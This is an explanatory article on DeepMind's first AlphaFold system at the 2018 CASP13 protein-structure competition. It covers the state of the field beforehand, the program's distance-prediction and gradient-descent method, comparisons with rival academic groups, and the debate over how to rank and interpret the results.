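# DeepMind's AlphaFold at CASP13 in 2018 and what structural biologists had expected

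## Protein structure prediction before December 2018 and what the field expected

AlphaFold is a computer program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind, Alphabet's London artificial intelligence company, entered it under the group name A7D in the 2018 round of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind test that researchers have held every two years since 1994. AlphaFold produced the most accurate predictions in the hardest category. The better-known AlphaFold 2 is a different system that DeepMind designed for the 2020 round.

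A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, drawn from twenty kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a compact shape, and the arrangement of its atoms once folded is the protein's structure. The structure largely determines what the protein can do, including what it binds to and which reactions it speeds up. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence of amino acids determines the structure, a result that *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (Wuyun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) dates to 1973. In principle, then, a computer should be able to predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

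Researchers try to predict protein structures because determining them by experiment is slow. Crystallographers have to purify a protein, get it to crystallise and then work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, don't need crystals but still take a lot of skilled work for each protein. Sequencing is cheap by comparison, and the gap between the number of known sequences and known structures has kept widening. Wuyun and colleagues count about 210,000 experimental structures and more than 250 million known sequences.

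Brute-force simulation of the atoms did not close that gap because, by the same review's estimate, it worked only for proteins of fewer than about 100 residues. Predictors therefore used structures that experimenters had already solved. Söding (2017), in *Big-data approaches to protein structure prediction*, estimated that about half of known proteins had a relative of known structure to start from. Nobody had found a satisfactory way to predict the structures of the other half.

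### How CASP tests predictions

CASP depends on experimenters who hold back their results. They tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and the organisers release only the sequences. According to *Target highlights in CASP13* (2019), 36 experimental groups in 14 countries offered 75 proteins and complexes for CASP13, the 2018 round. Of the 67 that stayed in the test, 58 came from crystallography, seven from cryo-electron microscopy and two from NMR.

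*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of the 2016 round, describes the procedure. Automated servers get three days to return a model, and expert groups usually get three weeks. Each group may submit up to five models per target and must name the one it trusts most. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. Predictors cannot see these structures beforehand, and assessors do not learn who made each model until they have reported their conclusions. In 2018 the assessors knew AlphaFold only as group 043.

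Many proteins consist of several compact parts, called domains, and CASP scores each domain as a separate target. It groups these targets mainly by how much help a predictor can get from known structures.

- Template-based modelling (TBM) covers domains for which a search with the sequence turns up a related protein of known structure. The predictor aligns the two sequences, copies the matching parts of the template, builds whatever is missing and refines the result.
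- Free modelling (FM) covers domains for which no such search finds a template. A similar shape may still exist among the known structures, but the sequence gives no easy way to find it.

Borderline cases go under FM/TBM.

CASP's standard score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted backbone matches the real one. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of residues that fall within a given distance of their true positions. It does this for limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the score is the mean of the four percentages:

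GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A model with 30 per cent of its residues within 1 ångström, 50 per cent within 2, 70 per cent within 4 and 90 per cent within 8 scores 60, the average of the four percentages. Because the limits range from 1 to 8 ångströms, a model with a roughly correct shape gets partial credit, but it must be precise to score near 100.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) give a rule of thumb for interpreting the scores in the organisers' report on CASP13, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. A random model scores between 20 and 30. A model scoring above about 50 has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 also has many of the atomic details right.

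Predictors also use the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the average, over all residues in the chain, of 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²), where d is a residue's distance from its true position and d₀ is a scale that grows with the length of the protein. A few badly placed residues therefore lower the score only slightly. Wuyun and colleagues treat a score above 0.5 as a sign that two structures share the same fold.

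Assessors judge models by more than one measure. In *Assessment of hard target modeling in CASP12 reveals an emerging role*, Abriata, Tamò and colleagues (2018) used GDT_TS and five other measures to shortlist models for the hard targets of 2016.

### Flat years, then coevolution

Predictions improved rapidly from a very low start in the first CASP rounds, but progress in free modelling then stalled. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed at CASP13 with his own method, plotted the average GDT_TS of the two best groups in each round. In his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he described the curve as basically flat for roughly ten years before CASP10 in 2012. He warned that the curve is only a rough guide because the difficulty of free-modelling targets varies between rounds.

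The leading approach in those years was fragment assembly. Rosetta, a program that David Baker's group first released in 1997, took three- and nine-residue pieces from known structures and swapped them into the model in search of a low-energy shape. It could work well on small proteins, but Moult and colleagues wrote that until 2016, models with the right fold were almost unknown for proteins longer than 100 residues.

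Information about which residues touch ended the stall. CASP counts two residues as in contact if particular carbon atoms in them are less than 8 ångströms apart. Enough correct contacts between distant parts of the chain will determine the fold, and evolutionary changes give clues to these contacts. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (2019) gives a simple example in which one of two touching residues mutates to carry a positive charge, and the other has to become negative to keep the contact. Predictors look for such coevolution in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), which lines up related proteins from many species position by position. Columns that change together suggest that the residues at those positions touch.

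The idea of predicting which residues are in contact in a folded protein dates from the early 1990s, and for about twenty years it worked badly. CASP judges these predictions by precision, the share of predicted contacts that are real. The usual test counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain, and only a method's most confident predictions, one for every five residues in the protein. Over those years the best methods' precision stayed at 20 per cent or slightly more.

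Early methods scored each pair of residues separately, so they could not tell contacts from indirect correlations. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A changes with B and B changes with C, so A and C also appear to change together even though they may be far apart.

To separate direct from indirect correlations, researchers fitted one statistical model to the whole alignment, with a separate coupling term for every pair of positions, and predicted contacts from the couplings. A toy calculation with ordinary correlations shows why this helps. If A and B correlate at 0.8, B and C also correlate at 0.8, and A and C are linked only through B, then A and C will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is strong enough to look like a contact. Subtracting the correlation explained by B leaves 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, so the false contact disappears. This correction is possible only when the model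 considers all the pairs together.

The method also needs a lot of data. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair can hold 400 combinations of amino acids, so there are nearly two million possible terms to estimate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical minimum at several hundred suitable sequences. Near-duplicates add little, since the method learns from differences between related sequences. This requirement held the field back for years. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), the peer-reviewed version of the blog post, reports that researchers had worked out the foundations of the approach by 1999 but could test it only in simulation, because large enough protein families were not yet available.

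The precision of contact predictions then rose quickly. Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, who judged this part of the 2016 round, reported in *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (2018) that the best group's average precision on FM domains rose from 27 per cent at CASP11 in 2014 to 47 per cent at CASP12. For a protein of 100 residues, that means about nine of the top twenty predicted contacts were correct, up from about five. At CASP12, 26 groups did better than the best group of 2014. Alignment depth accounted for over half of the variation in precision between targets, and protein length for almost none.

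How much of the jump came from better methods is less certain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mainly credit the proper treatment of indirect correlation. Schaarschmidt and colleagues also point to machine learning and the growth of sequence databases. Buchan and Jones, whose server reached 43 per cent, cautioned in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* (2017) that limitations in the assessment may have made it look better than it was. The organisers later found very little difference in average difficulty between the FM targets of recent rounds, which is some evidence that easier targets did not cause the jump. But their difficulty scale ignores how many related sequences a target has, so it can't separate the effect of better statistics from that of deeper alignments.

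Better contact predictions led to better structures. At CASP12, half of the 32 free-modelling targets longer than 100 residues had at least one model above 50 GDT_TS. For the target with the deepest alignment, the best model scored 80, while 20 automated servers averaged 39. In their slides for the December 2018 meeting, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro counted CASP12 as the first of two huge transformations in a row.

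### What people expected in the autumn of 2018

No poll of structural biologists or dated numerical forecast of the CASP13 results seems to exist from before the December meeting. Any account of what they expected is therefore an inference from trends, passing remarks in papers and later recollections.

General reviews of the folding problem are the least useful evidence of what the field expected. *The protein folding problem* (2007) described structure prediction as already "quite good", and *The protein-folding problem, 50 years on* (2012) called it far more successful than people had thought possible in the early days. Both appeared while free modelling was barely improving. The 2012 review partly credited the large number of known structures, so its optimism probably came more from template-based prediction than from progress on proteins without templates.

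After the 2016 round, Moult and colleagues, who organised CASP, expected contact prediction to become increasingly useful as genome sequencing added sequences to the alignments. They set no date for solving structure prediction, and they noted that computed models were still seldom as accurate as X-ray structures. They also recalled that CASP had added a category for refining rough models in 2008, partly in the belief that database-mining methods were near their limit and that only a return to physics would produce models as accurate as experimental structures. By 2016 they thought this belief was partly right, since three of the four best refinement methods used physical simulation.

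Schaarschmidt and colleagues fed the contact predictions from CASP12 into Rosetta for 14 free-modeling targets, producing about 2.6 million models. The contacts helped for most targets, and for one the best model rose from 35 to 52 GDT_TS, which turned a wrong fold into a roughly right one. But the models for seven of the 14 targets stayed poor whichever contacts were used, and for another target some almost perfectly correct contact lists gave little or no improvement. The assessors concluded that it remained to be seen how better contact prediction would translate into better structures "within the coming years".

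Developers of prediction methods wrote in a similar tone. *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction* (2018), from a large joint effort by competing groups, said that "many hurdles still remain". *DeepConPred2* (2018), published weeks before the meeting, ranked contact prediction and contact-assisted folding among the "most challenging and promising problems" in structural bioinformatics. These phrases suggest that the developers did not think a solution was close, though people introducing their own methods have little reason to call a problem nearly solved.

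The field nevertheless had good reason to expect another jump. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2017), from the computer scientist Jinbo Xu's group, applied to proteins a type of deep neural network that had recently won image-recognition contests. The network predicted all of a protein's contacts at once, much as it might label every pixel in a picture. Xu's server led the contact rankings at CASP12, but AlQuraishi notes that the method was not yet complete enough to affect that round's three-dimensional models, so its benefit to structure prediction was still to come. Anyone extending the trend in late 2018 could reasonably have expected a gain at least as large as the recent average.

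There is much less evidence of what experimental structural biologists expected than of what the developers of prediction programs expected. In January 2017 Baker's group published models for more than 600 protein families of unknown structure, using sequences gathered from soil, water and other environments. Williams (2017), in *Unknown Protein Structures Predicted*, asked David Eisenberg, a protein biochemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the work. Eisenberg said that computational methods could now produce "very good models of protein structures" and called this "a big deal". His comment was about one paper and included no forecast. SWISS-MODEL, a public server for template-based models, was handling about one request a minute, so many biologists already used predictions where a template existed. We do not know whether they expected to be able to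 do so without one.

The closest thing to a prediction about CASP13 itself was the expectation among some specialists that Xu would win. A few weeks before the results became public, he posted a preprint on a new version of his method. It estimated the probability of each of a series of distances between two residues, such as a 10 per cent chance of 4 to 4.5 ångströms, instead of predicting whether they touch. The method did well on a subset of the CASP13 targets, and AlQuraishi remembers that "the buzz among some of us was that Xu's approach would win". He was a competitor recalling colleagues' talk, and he wrote this after the meeting, so it is evidence only of what one circle of specialists thought. They were right about the importance of distances. DeepMind had arrived at the same idea, apparently independently, but AlphaFold used the full range of probabilities to fold the protein, while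 Xu's program reduced them to upper and lower limits.

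## How the first AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold worked in two stages. A neural network first estimated the distance between each pair of residues in the folded protein. An optimisation program then bent a model of the chain to match those estimates as closely as possible. DeepMind changed the second stage partway through CASP13, and *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the final version.

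### From sequence to distances

The program began by searching sequence databases and building a multiple sequence alignment (MSA) for the target protein. It then fitted a statistical model that separates direct from indirect coevolution. CCMpred, an existing contact-prediction program, reduced such a model's parameters for each pair of positions to a single number, the strength of the coupling. DeepMind gave its network a similar number for each pair and all 484 parameters behind it, along with information about each position, such as how often each amino acid occurs there.

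The network's input was a square grid with a row and a column for every residue, so each cell held the data on one pair of residues, like a pixel in an image. The network was a stack of 220 residual blocks, each of which computed a correction and added it to its input, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train. Each block updated a cell using a three-by-three set of cells, spaced 1, 2, 4 or 8 apart in successive blocks. The wider spacings carried information across the grid quickly.

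The network processed the grid in patches of 64 by 64 cells. Each patch covered the pairs between one run of 64 residues and another, and the two runs could lie far apart in the chain, so the network could still predict long-range contacts. Working in patches limited memory use and helped with a shortage of data. In *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, one of the team's two CASP13 talks, Evans, Jumper and colleagues contrasted the 29,427 protein domains they had to train on with the 15 million labelled pictures that image-recognition researchers had. The team could get thousands of different training examples from one protein by shifting the patches at random. For a new protein, the program averaged the results from overlapping patches and from four separately trained networks.

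For each pair of residues, the network gave a probability to each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms, so each range was about 0.3 ångströms wide. Together, these distributions are called the distogram. Narrower distributions, which indicated less uncertainty, tended to be more accurate.

A second, similar network predicted the backbone angles. The backbone can rotate around two bonds in each residue, and the angles of these rotations, φ and ψ, largely determine the path of the chain. The network predicted a probability for each combination of φ and ψ in steps of 10 degrees.

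### From distances to a structure

The program turned the distogram into a potential, a score that is low when a shape agrees well with the predictions. If d is the distance between two residues in a candidate shape, the distance part of the potential is

V_distance = Σ [ −log P(d | sequence, alignment) + log P(d | length) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of residues. The first probability comes from the distogram. The second is a reference, an estimate of how common that distance would be in any protein of the same length. A smaller network supplied it, which DeepMind had trained without the alignment and without the sequence, apart from a marker for the amino acid glycine. The correction is there because some distances are common in every protein, so a high probability for one of them is weak evidence about this protein.

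Suppose the distogram assigns a probability of 0.40 to a distance and the reference assigns it 0.05. With natural logarithms, the pair contributes −log 0.40 + log 0.05, or about −2.1, which favours the shape. If the distogram assigns 0.02 and the reference 0.10, the pair contributes about +1.6, which counts against the shape.

The program drew a smooth curve through these values so that the potential had a slope at every distance. It made the curve flat beyond 18 ångströms, where distances are harder to predict, so pairs that far apart had no influence on the fold. It then added a term for the predicted angles and a term from Rosetta that penalises overlapping atoms. The team tried weighting the three terms differently, but no combination clearly beat equal weights.

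AlQuraishi stressed in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold's potential is not an energy in the usual physical sense. Rosetta has one energy function for all proteins, but AlphaFold built a new potential for each target from its alignment, so the potential described the typical shape of a protein family. AlQuraishi therefore thought that methods of this kind would be much less informative about a single mutated or newly designed protein.

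The program used gradient descent to find a shape with a low potential. It calculated how a small turn of each backbone angle would change the potential, turned all the angles in the direction that lowered it, and repeated this for hundreds of steps. The algorithm, L-BFGS, uses the slopes from recent steps to choose better next steps. Large parts of the chain could move in a single run, but a run could end in a shape that no small change would improve, even though a better shape existed.

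The program therefore ran the descent 5,000 times for each chain at CASP13. The first runs started from angles drawn from the network's predictions. Once the program had a pool of the 20 best shapes, it started 90 per cent of new runs from one of those, with 30 degrees of random noise added to the angles. These "noisy restarts" helped very little, giving an average TM-score of 0.641 on the team's test proteins, compared with 0.636 when every run started from freshly drawn angles.

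Up to this point the model had a backbone but no complete side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. Rosetta added them and adjusted the whole structure, using both its own energy function and AlphaFold's distance potential. This last step raised the average TM-score by 0.007.

### Which parts mattered

Senior and colleagues tested the potential by removing one part at a time and refolding 377 test proteins. Without the distance term, the average TM-score fell to 0.266, far below the 0.5 that usually marks a correct fold. Removing the angle term, the reference correction or the Rosetta term lowered the score only slightly. The test proteins were easier than the CASP13 domains, so the scores would not carry over, but removing the distance term had a much larger effect than removing any other part.

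The team also merged the 64 distance ranges into fewer, wider ones. Accuracy fell only when fewer than six ranges remained. The folding stage evidently needed more than a yes-or-no prediction of whether two residues were in contact, but it didn't need most of the distogram's fine detail.

The distance predictions in turn depended on the alignment. When the team converted them into contacts and checked them on 27 FM domains from CASP12, a single network had a precision of 50.7 per cent, counting one predicted long-range contact per residue. Evans and colleagues reported that this dropped to 13.6 per cent without the information from related sequences. But Foldit's *AlphaFold* (2020), an explainer for players of an online protein-folding game, reports that AlphaFold correctly predicted the structure of a protein designed by the game's players, even though it had no related sequences.

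### A change of method during CASP13

DeepMind began CASP13 with two versions of fragment assembly rather than the method described above, according to the team's conference abstract, *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring*. A neural network generated the fragments, nine residues at a time, whereas Rosetta took them from known structures. The program swapped these generated fragments into the model by simulated annealing, a search that accepts some harmful changes early on to avoid getting stuck. One version evaluated the results using the distance potential plus a Rosetta score, and the other used a network trained to estimate a model's quality directly. Both had to estimate where a long chain divided into domains, fold the domains separately and join them.

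Partway through the round, the team found that plain gradient descent on the whole chain also worked. From target T0975 onwards, it used gradient descent alongside one of the fragment-assembly versions, and its first-choice model always came from gradient descent. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, the team's first paper on the system, described gradient descent as "on-par" with searches that needed more computation. In the 2020 paper's results, gradient descent was better on average in every category of target, although fragment assembly did better on some proteins. That comparison includes gradient-descent runs that the team made afterwards for the earlier targets, so part of it was not a blind test.

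The late switch also shows that AlphaFold's results did not depend on one search method. The team drew this conclusion in its other talk, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, saying that sampling was "declining in importance relative to the initial network predictions".

The same talk had a slide headed "What went wrong", which listed the late discovery of gradient descent and three other problems:

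- T0999, a chain of 1,589 residues, broke the automated pipeline, and the team had to divide it into domains by hand.
- The system showed false confidence. Its candidate models resembled one another even when they were wrong, which wasted some of the five submissions that CASP allows.
- It could not produce a cis proline, an uncommon arrangement of the backbone next to the amino acid proline.

In the talk on the neural networks, the team said that accuracy was much worse for proteins with few or no relatives in the databases. It also named two template-based domains, T0961-D1 and T0966-D1, on which AlphaFold fell 35 and 38 GDT_TS points behind. AlphaFold did not use templates, even when good ones were available.

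### How Xu's and Zhang's methods differed

The most useful comparisons are with Xu's RaptorX servers and with the group of Yang Zhang, then at the University of Michigan, which came second to DeepMind in free modelling. All three groups used deep networks and alignments but passed different information to the folding stage.

| | AlphaFold | Xu | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | Probabilities for a range of distances | Probabilities for a range of distances | Contact or no contact |
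| Information used in folding | The whole distribution | Upper and lower limits | Predicted contacts |
| Folding method | Fragment assembly, later gradient descent | CNS, a program for solving experimental structures | I-TASSER, a sophisticated folding engine |
| Templates | No | Not in the main distance-based server | Yes |

AlQuraishi wrote in his blog post that Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair. He corrected this in his peer-reviewed letter, explaining that RaptorX used the mean and variance of each distribution to set the two limits. This method still lost much of the information. If a distribution has one peak at 6 ångströms and another at 14, its mean is near 10, a distance to which the network may have assigned a low probability. AlphaFold's potential could keep both peaks.

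Xu's own results suggest that predicting distances worked better than predicting contacts. In his CASP13 talk, *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, he reported refolding 37 hard targets from CASP12. His distance-based method found the right fold for 21 of them, and his contact-based method for 10. The structures were already public, so these were not blind predictions.

In CASP13, however, Zhang's contact-based servers did at least as well as Xu's distance-based ones. By Xu's figures, Zhang's best server averaged a TM-score of 0.524 on the 32 FM targets open to servers and Xu's best averaged 0.501, counting the best of five models for each target. Xu emphasised in his talk that his method used no fragments, energy function or folding simulation. Zhang's group used all three, which seems to have made up for contacts being less informative than distances.

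### Insight or engineering

Researchers at the meeting argued over whether DeepMind had won through scientific insight or through engineering and money. AlQuraishi guessed in the blog post that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas, chiefly using whole distance distributions as a potential and correcting them with a reference. He credited the other half to neural network engineering. He gave no calculation for this split, and it does not appear in the peer-reviewed letter.

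Few of the ideas were entirely new. Xu had co-written a 2012 paper that derived a potential from predicted distances, and *3 = 1 + 2*, a later commentary on the field, traces fragment-free folding with protein-specific scores back nearly ten years before AlphaFold's success. AlQuraishi accepted in his letter that protein-specific potentials were not new but counted the learned reference as an innovation. He had been surprised by how much the reference seemed to help, but in tests that DeepMind published in 2020, removing it reduced accuracy only slightly. The best-supported innovation is using the full distribution to fold the protein directly. Most specialists, including DeepMind's team at first, had assumed that folding needed a complicated search.

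The evidence is mixed on how much a better network contributed to AlphaFold's lead. At the meeting, DeepMind reported that its contact precision on the FM domains was level with the best rival's, at 44.7 per cent when counting one long-range contact per residue. If so, the network can't explain much of AlphaFold's lead over Xu, who had the top-ranked contact predictor. But *The whole is greater than its parts*, a later comparison of contact predictors on CASP13 targets, put AlphaFold's long-range accuracy at 72.5 per cent and RaptorX's at 69.5. Contact scores are also a crude test of a distogram, because they only measure whether the network correctly predicted which residues were within 8 ångströms of each other. AlphaFold's distributions could have been more accurate at other distances without raising its score.

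Computing power alone does not convincingly explain AlphaFold's success either. Senior and colleagues trained the network on eight graphics processors in about five days, which many university groups could have managed. However, that figure covers only one training run and leaves out the designs that the team tried and dropped. AlQuraishi argued that DeepMind's resources mattered here, because about ten researchers with plenty of computers could test and discard ideas much faster than an academic group. The team also had advice from David Jones of University College London, whose group built one of the leading contact servers at CASP12.

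AlQuraishi also suggested that academics already had most of what they needed. Xu had the better information and Zhang the better folding engine, but they were competitors who worked largely in secret between CASP rounds. Together, he thought, they might have built something that rivalled AlphaFold, though he called this "highly speculative". Their servers' similar scores make it plausible, because each group was weak where the other was strong. Baker's group later combined predicted distances with Rosetta in a program called trRosetta. According to Foldit, this program improved accuracy further by also predicting how pairs of residues are oriented. But Baker's group built on AlphaFold's method, so its success doesn't show how soon academics would have achieved this without DeepMind.

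## The CASP13 results and how assessors and researchers judged them

AlphaFold came first in free modelling (FM) at CASP13, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. CASP ranks groups by summed z-score. Using the best of each group's five models, Senior and colleagues report totals of 52.8 for AlphaFold and 36.6 for Zhang's group, which came second, on the 31 FM domains. Adding the 12 FM/TBM domains raises the totals to 68.3 and 48.2. Across all 43 domains, AlphaFold's models averaged about 1.6 standard deviations better than the typical entry, and Zhang's about 1.1.

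The gap was somewhat wider in the number of good models. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of 0.7 or more on 24 of the 43 domains, and Zhang's group did so on 14. A score of 0.5 usually marks a correct fold. High accuracy was still uncommon. In their first paper on the system, Senior and colleagues reported an average GDT_TS of 61.4, with only 11 of the 43 domains at 70 or above. Kahn (2020), in *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins*, put AlphaFold's average for the hardest class of proteins at 58, about six points above the next team.

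Feldman (2018), citing The Guardian, reported in *DeepMind Stops Playing Games, Debuts AI Software for Predicting Protein Structures* that AlphaFold made the most accurate prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, while the second-placed team did so for only three.

| Measure | What it counts | AlphaFold | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score, FM | Standard deviations above the average entry, added over 31 domains | 52.8 | 36.6 |
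| Summed z-score, FM and FM/TBM | The same, over 43 domains | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| TM-score of 0.7 or more | Domains with a good overall shape | 24 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Average GDT_TS, hardest class | Closeness of the backbone | 58 | About 52 |
| Most accurate model | Domains on which the group beat everyone else | 25 of 43 | 3 of 43 |

The last gap looks so much larger because a count of first places ignores margins and gives no credit for coming second. If one group scored 60 on each of ten domains and another scored 58, the count would be ten to nil. Zhang's group also entered two automated servers, Zhang-Server and QUARK, which could take first places from its main entry. The remaining 15 first places went to other entries. In their conference slides, Abriata and Dal Peraro list six groups outside the top five, including Baker's and one of Xu's, that each produced the sole best model for at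 least one target.

### The dispute over z-scores

CASP doesn't simply average the raw scores because a GDT_TS of 50 may be outstanding on a hard target and poor on an easy one. A z-score instead compares a model with the other models of the same target:

z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

An invented example shows how this rewards a good model that nobody else matched. Suppose five groups each model two targets, with these GDT_TS scores:

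| | Target 1 | z-score | Target 2 | z-score | Average GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | +2.0 | 40 | −2.0 | 55 |
| Each of the other four | 40 | −0.5 | 70 | +0.5 | 55 |

The averages for the two targets are 46 and 64, and the standard deviation is 12 for both. Group A's 70 earns a z-score of 2, while the other groups' 70s earn only 0.5 each because several groups scored 70 on the same target, which raised its average.

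The rankings also depend on how the scoring treats bad models. CASP's Prediction Center, which scores the entries, discards models more than two standard deviations below the average, recalculates the z-scores, and then raises any that fall below a floor of either −2 or 0 to that floor. All five groups in the example have the same average GDT_TS, and they all total zero with a floor of −2, but with a floor of 0 Group A gets 2 and the others get 0.5. A floor of 0 therefore favours a group that does very well on some targets and badly on others.

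Some of AlphaFold's results were outstanding. In the DeepMind team's talk on its neural networks, Evans and colleagues reported that AlphaFold's first-choice model of one domain, T0990-D3, scored 48.7 GDT_TS. That score would be unremarkable on an easy target, but here it was 29.5 points ahead of the nearest rival.

On 30 November 2018, with the rankings already online, a user of CASP's forum objected that z-scores favour new methods. As davidjohnson (2018), in *An alternative ranking table*, argued, a group using an established template method may build an excellent model and gain little, because many others will have built nearly the same one. He averaged the GDT scores for all 112 domains open to every group and got a different order:

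- Zhang, 71.7
- MULTICOM, from Jianlin Cheng's group at the University of Missouri, 71.0
- A7D, 70.5

The poster gave no affiliation, and the username alone doesn't identify him. The account dated from 2010, and the forum's index shows no replies to the post. He called DeepMind's entry "an extremely outstanding addition to the community".

His arithmetic is a fair objection to calling AlphaFold the best all-round predictor of 2018, but it is weak evidence about free modelling. AlphaFold used no templates, and 61 of the 104 domains that CASP eventually scored for all groups were template-based. If AlphaFold led Zhang by six points on the 31 FM domains, it must have trailed by roughly four points on the other 81 to finish 1.2 points behind overall. A few failures could account for much of that deficit, such as the two template-based domains on which AlphaFold fell more than 30 points behind.

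AlphaFold still ranked first in CASP's official table for all 104 domains. With a floor of −2, the Prediction Center's totals are 120.4 for AlphaFold (A7D), 107.6 for Zhang and 99.5 for MULTICOM. Raising the floor to 0 adds 7.6 to AlphaFold's total and only 0.6 to Zhang's. AlphaFold evidently produced more models that were worse than average, as davidjohnson had noticed, but it kept a clear lead even when those models counted against it.

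In the template-based category alone, AlphaFold ranked fourth on each group's first-choice model and first on the best of each group's five, so its first choice was often not its best model. Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, found that modifying a template still gave the best results when a close relative of known structure existed, but that deep learning could do very well without an explicit template when the relatives were more distant.

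### How unusual the jump was

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi compared the free-modelling results with the trend of earlier rounds. He described AlphaFold's advance as "roughly two CASPs in one", or about 1.8 times the average gain in GDT_TS per round between CASP10 in 2012 and CASP12 in 2016. The runner-up's gain almost exactly matched that average. By this estimate, the academic field progressed about as much as expected from the earlier trend.

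The post gives the comparison as a graph. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the pseudonymous blogger automatic-ally (2018) estimated from the graph that the rise was about 18 points, from 40 to 58. By that estimate, an average gain would have been about ten points.

That average is an unreliable baseline because it covers only two intervals between rounds, and AlQuraishi told readers to take it with "a mountainful of salt". He also noted that the gain between CASP11 and CASP12 was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's. If so, the average combines one very large gain with one very small one, and AlphaFold looks exceptional partly because of the small one. The 2018 jump was about the same size as the one in 2016, but it was unusual in coming so soon afterward and in leaving the second-placed group so far behind.

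The 2016 gain produced few if any headlines. AlQuraishi was sure that an academic group with AlphaFold's results would not have received the same coverage, and he attributed much of the attention to DeepMind's publicity operation. He thought the attention was good for the field.

His caveat that targets change between rounds matters less here, because Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the free-modelling targets of 2016 and 2018 were almost equally similar to known structures.

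The result looks less like a solution on a stricter score, GDT_HA, which works like GDT_TS but halves the distance limits to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If a model has 10 per cent of its residues within 0.5 ångströms, 30 per cent within 1, 50 per cent within 2, 70 per cent within 4 and 90 per cent within 8, it scores 60 on GDT_TS but 40 on GDT_HA. AlQuraishi's graph of GDT_HA also showed good progress, but the best groups were much further from a perfect score than on GDT_TS.

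Both scores average over the whole protein, which can hide an error in the part a biologist cares about. A drug designer, for example, needs the predicted pocket where a drug binds to be accurate to about 1 ångström. AlQuraishi thought it was unclear whether CASP13 had brought any detectable progress toward that accuracy. He nevertheless kept the phrase "anomalous leap" when he turned the post into a peer-reviewed letter.

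### The assessors' verdict

CASP's organisers and assessors gave more of the credit to the field as a whole. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold "had the most accurate results overall", but their main finding was that many groups had improved. In earlier rounds, the accuracy of the best models fell steeply as targets became harder. In 2018 it stayed above 60 GDT_TS even for the hardest targets. The average of the six best groups on each target showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern, so the improvement was not due to DeepMind alone.

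Contact prediction also improved across several groups. The best group's precision on free-modelling targets rose from 47 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent, which the organisers attributed to deep learning. For ten of the 31 targets, every contact in the best group's short list was correct, but that list holds only one contact for every five residues, many fewer than a protein has. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (2019) reported performance of only about 24 per cent on a score that also penalises missed contacts, and much room for improvement.

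The organisers' boldest claim was that the long-standing problem of protein folding was "essentially solved", but they limited this to predicting the fold of a single protein chain or domain when enough related sequences are available, usually at least a few dozen. Their rule-of-thumb threshold for a correct fold was 50 GDT_TS. At least one model passed this threshold for every free-modelling target whose alignment had at least as many effectively different sequences as the protein had residues, and for most targets with a tenth as many sequences per residue. The organisers added that the models were "still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures" and from supporting structure-based drug design.

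AlQuraishi said the problem was not solved, and estimated that the field could predict the overall fold very well in perhaps 30 per cent of cases and reasonably well in another 20 per cent. His judgement and the organisers' conflict less than they seem to, because they used different measures. The organisers took the best model submitted for each target and asked whether it had the right fold. AlQuraishi plotted the average score of the leading groups and wanted it to reach about 85 before calling even the overall fold solved. His standard is closer to what a biologist needs, because someone with a new protein can't know in advance which of about a hundred groups will have the best model.

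Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hard targets, ranked groups by GDT_TS and a score for how well each model's helices and strands were arranged. The same groups came top with either score alone. Their slides describe 12 hard domains for which many groups came close to atomic detail in the backbone. For one of these, the 139-residue domain T1001-D1, they found a cluster of 106 similar models. The model they picked as best came from a group other than DeepMind and had an average error of 2.3 ångströms, although the alignment for this protein contained very few sequences.

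They published their assessment as *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), where they called the improvement "sizable" and reported that every domain had at least one model that roughly captured its fold. But at the December meeting they had been unable to choose a best model for two very difficult domains. The closest attempt at one lacked a strand, and the models of the other had a good central sheet but misplaced ends.

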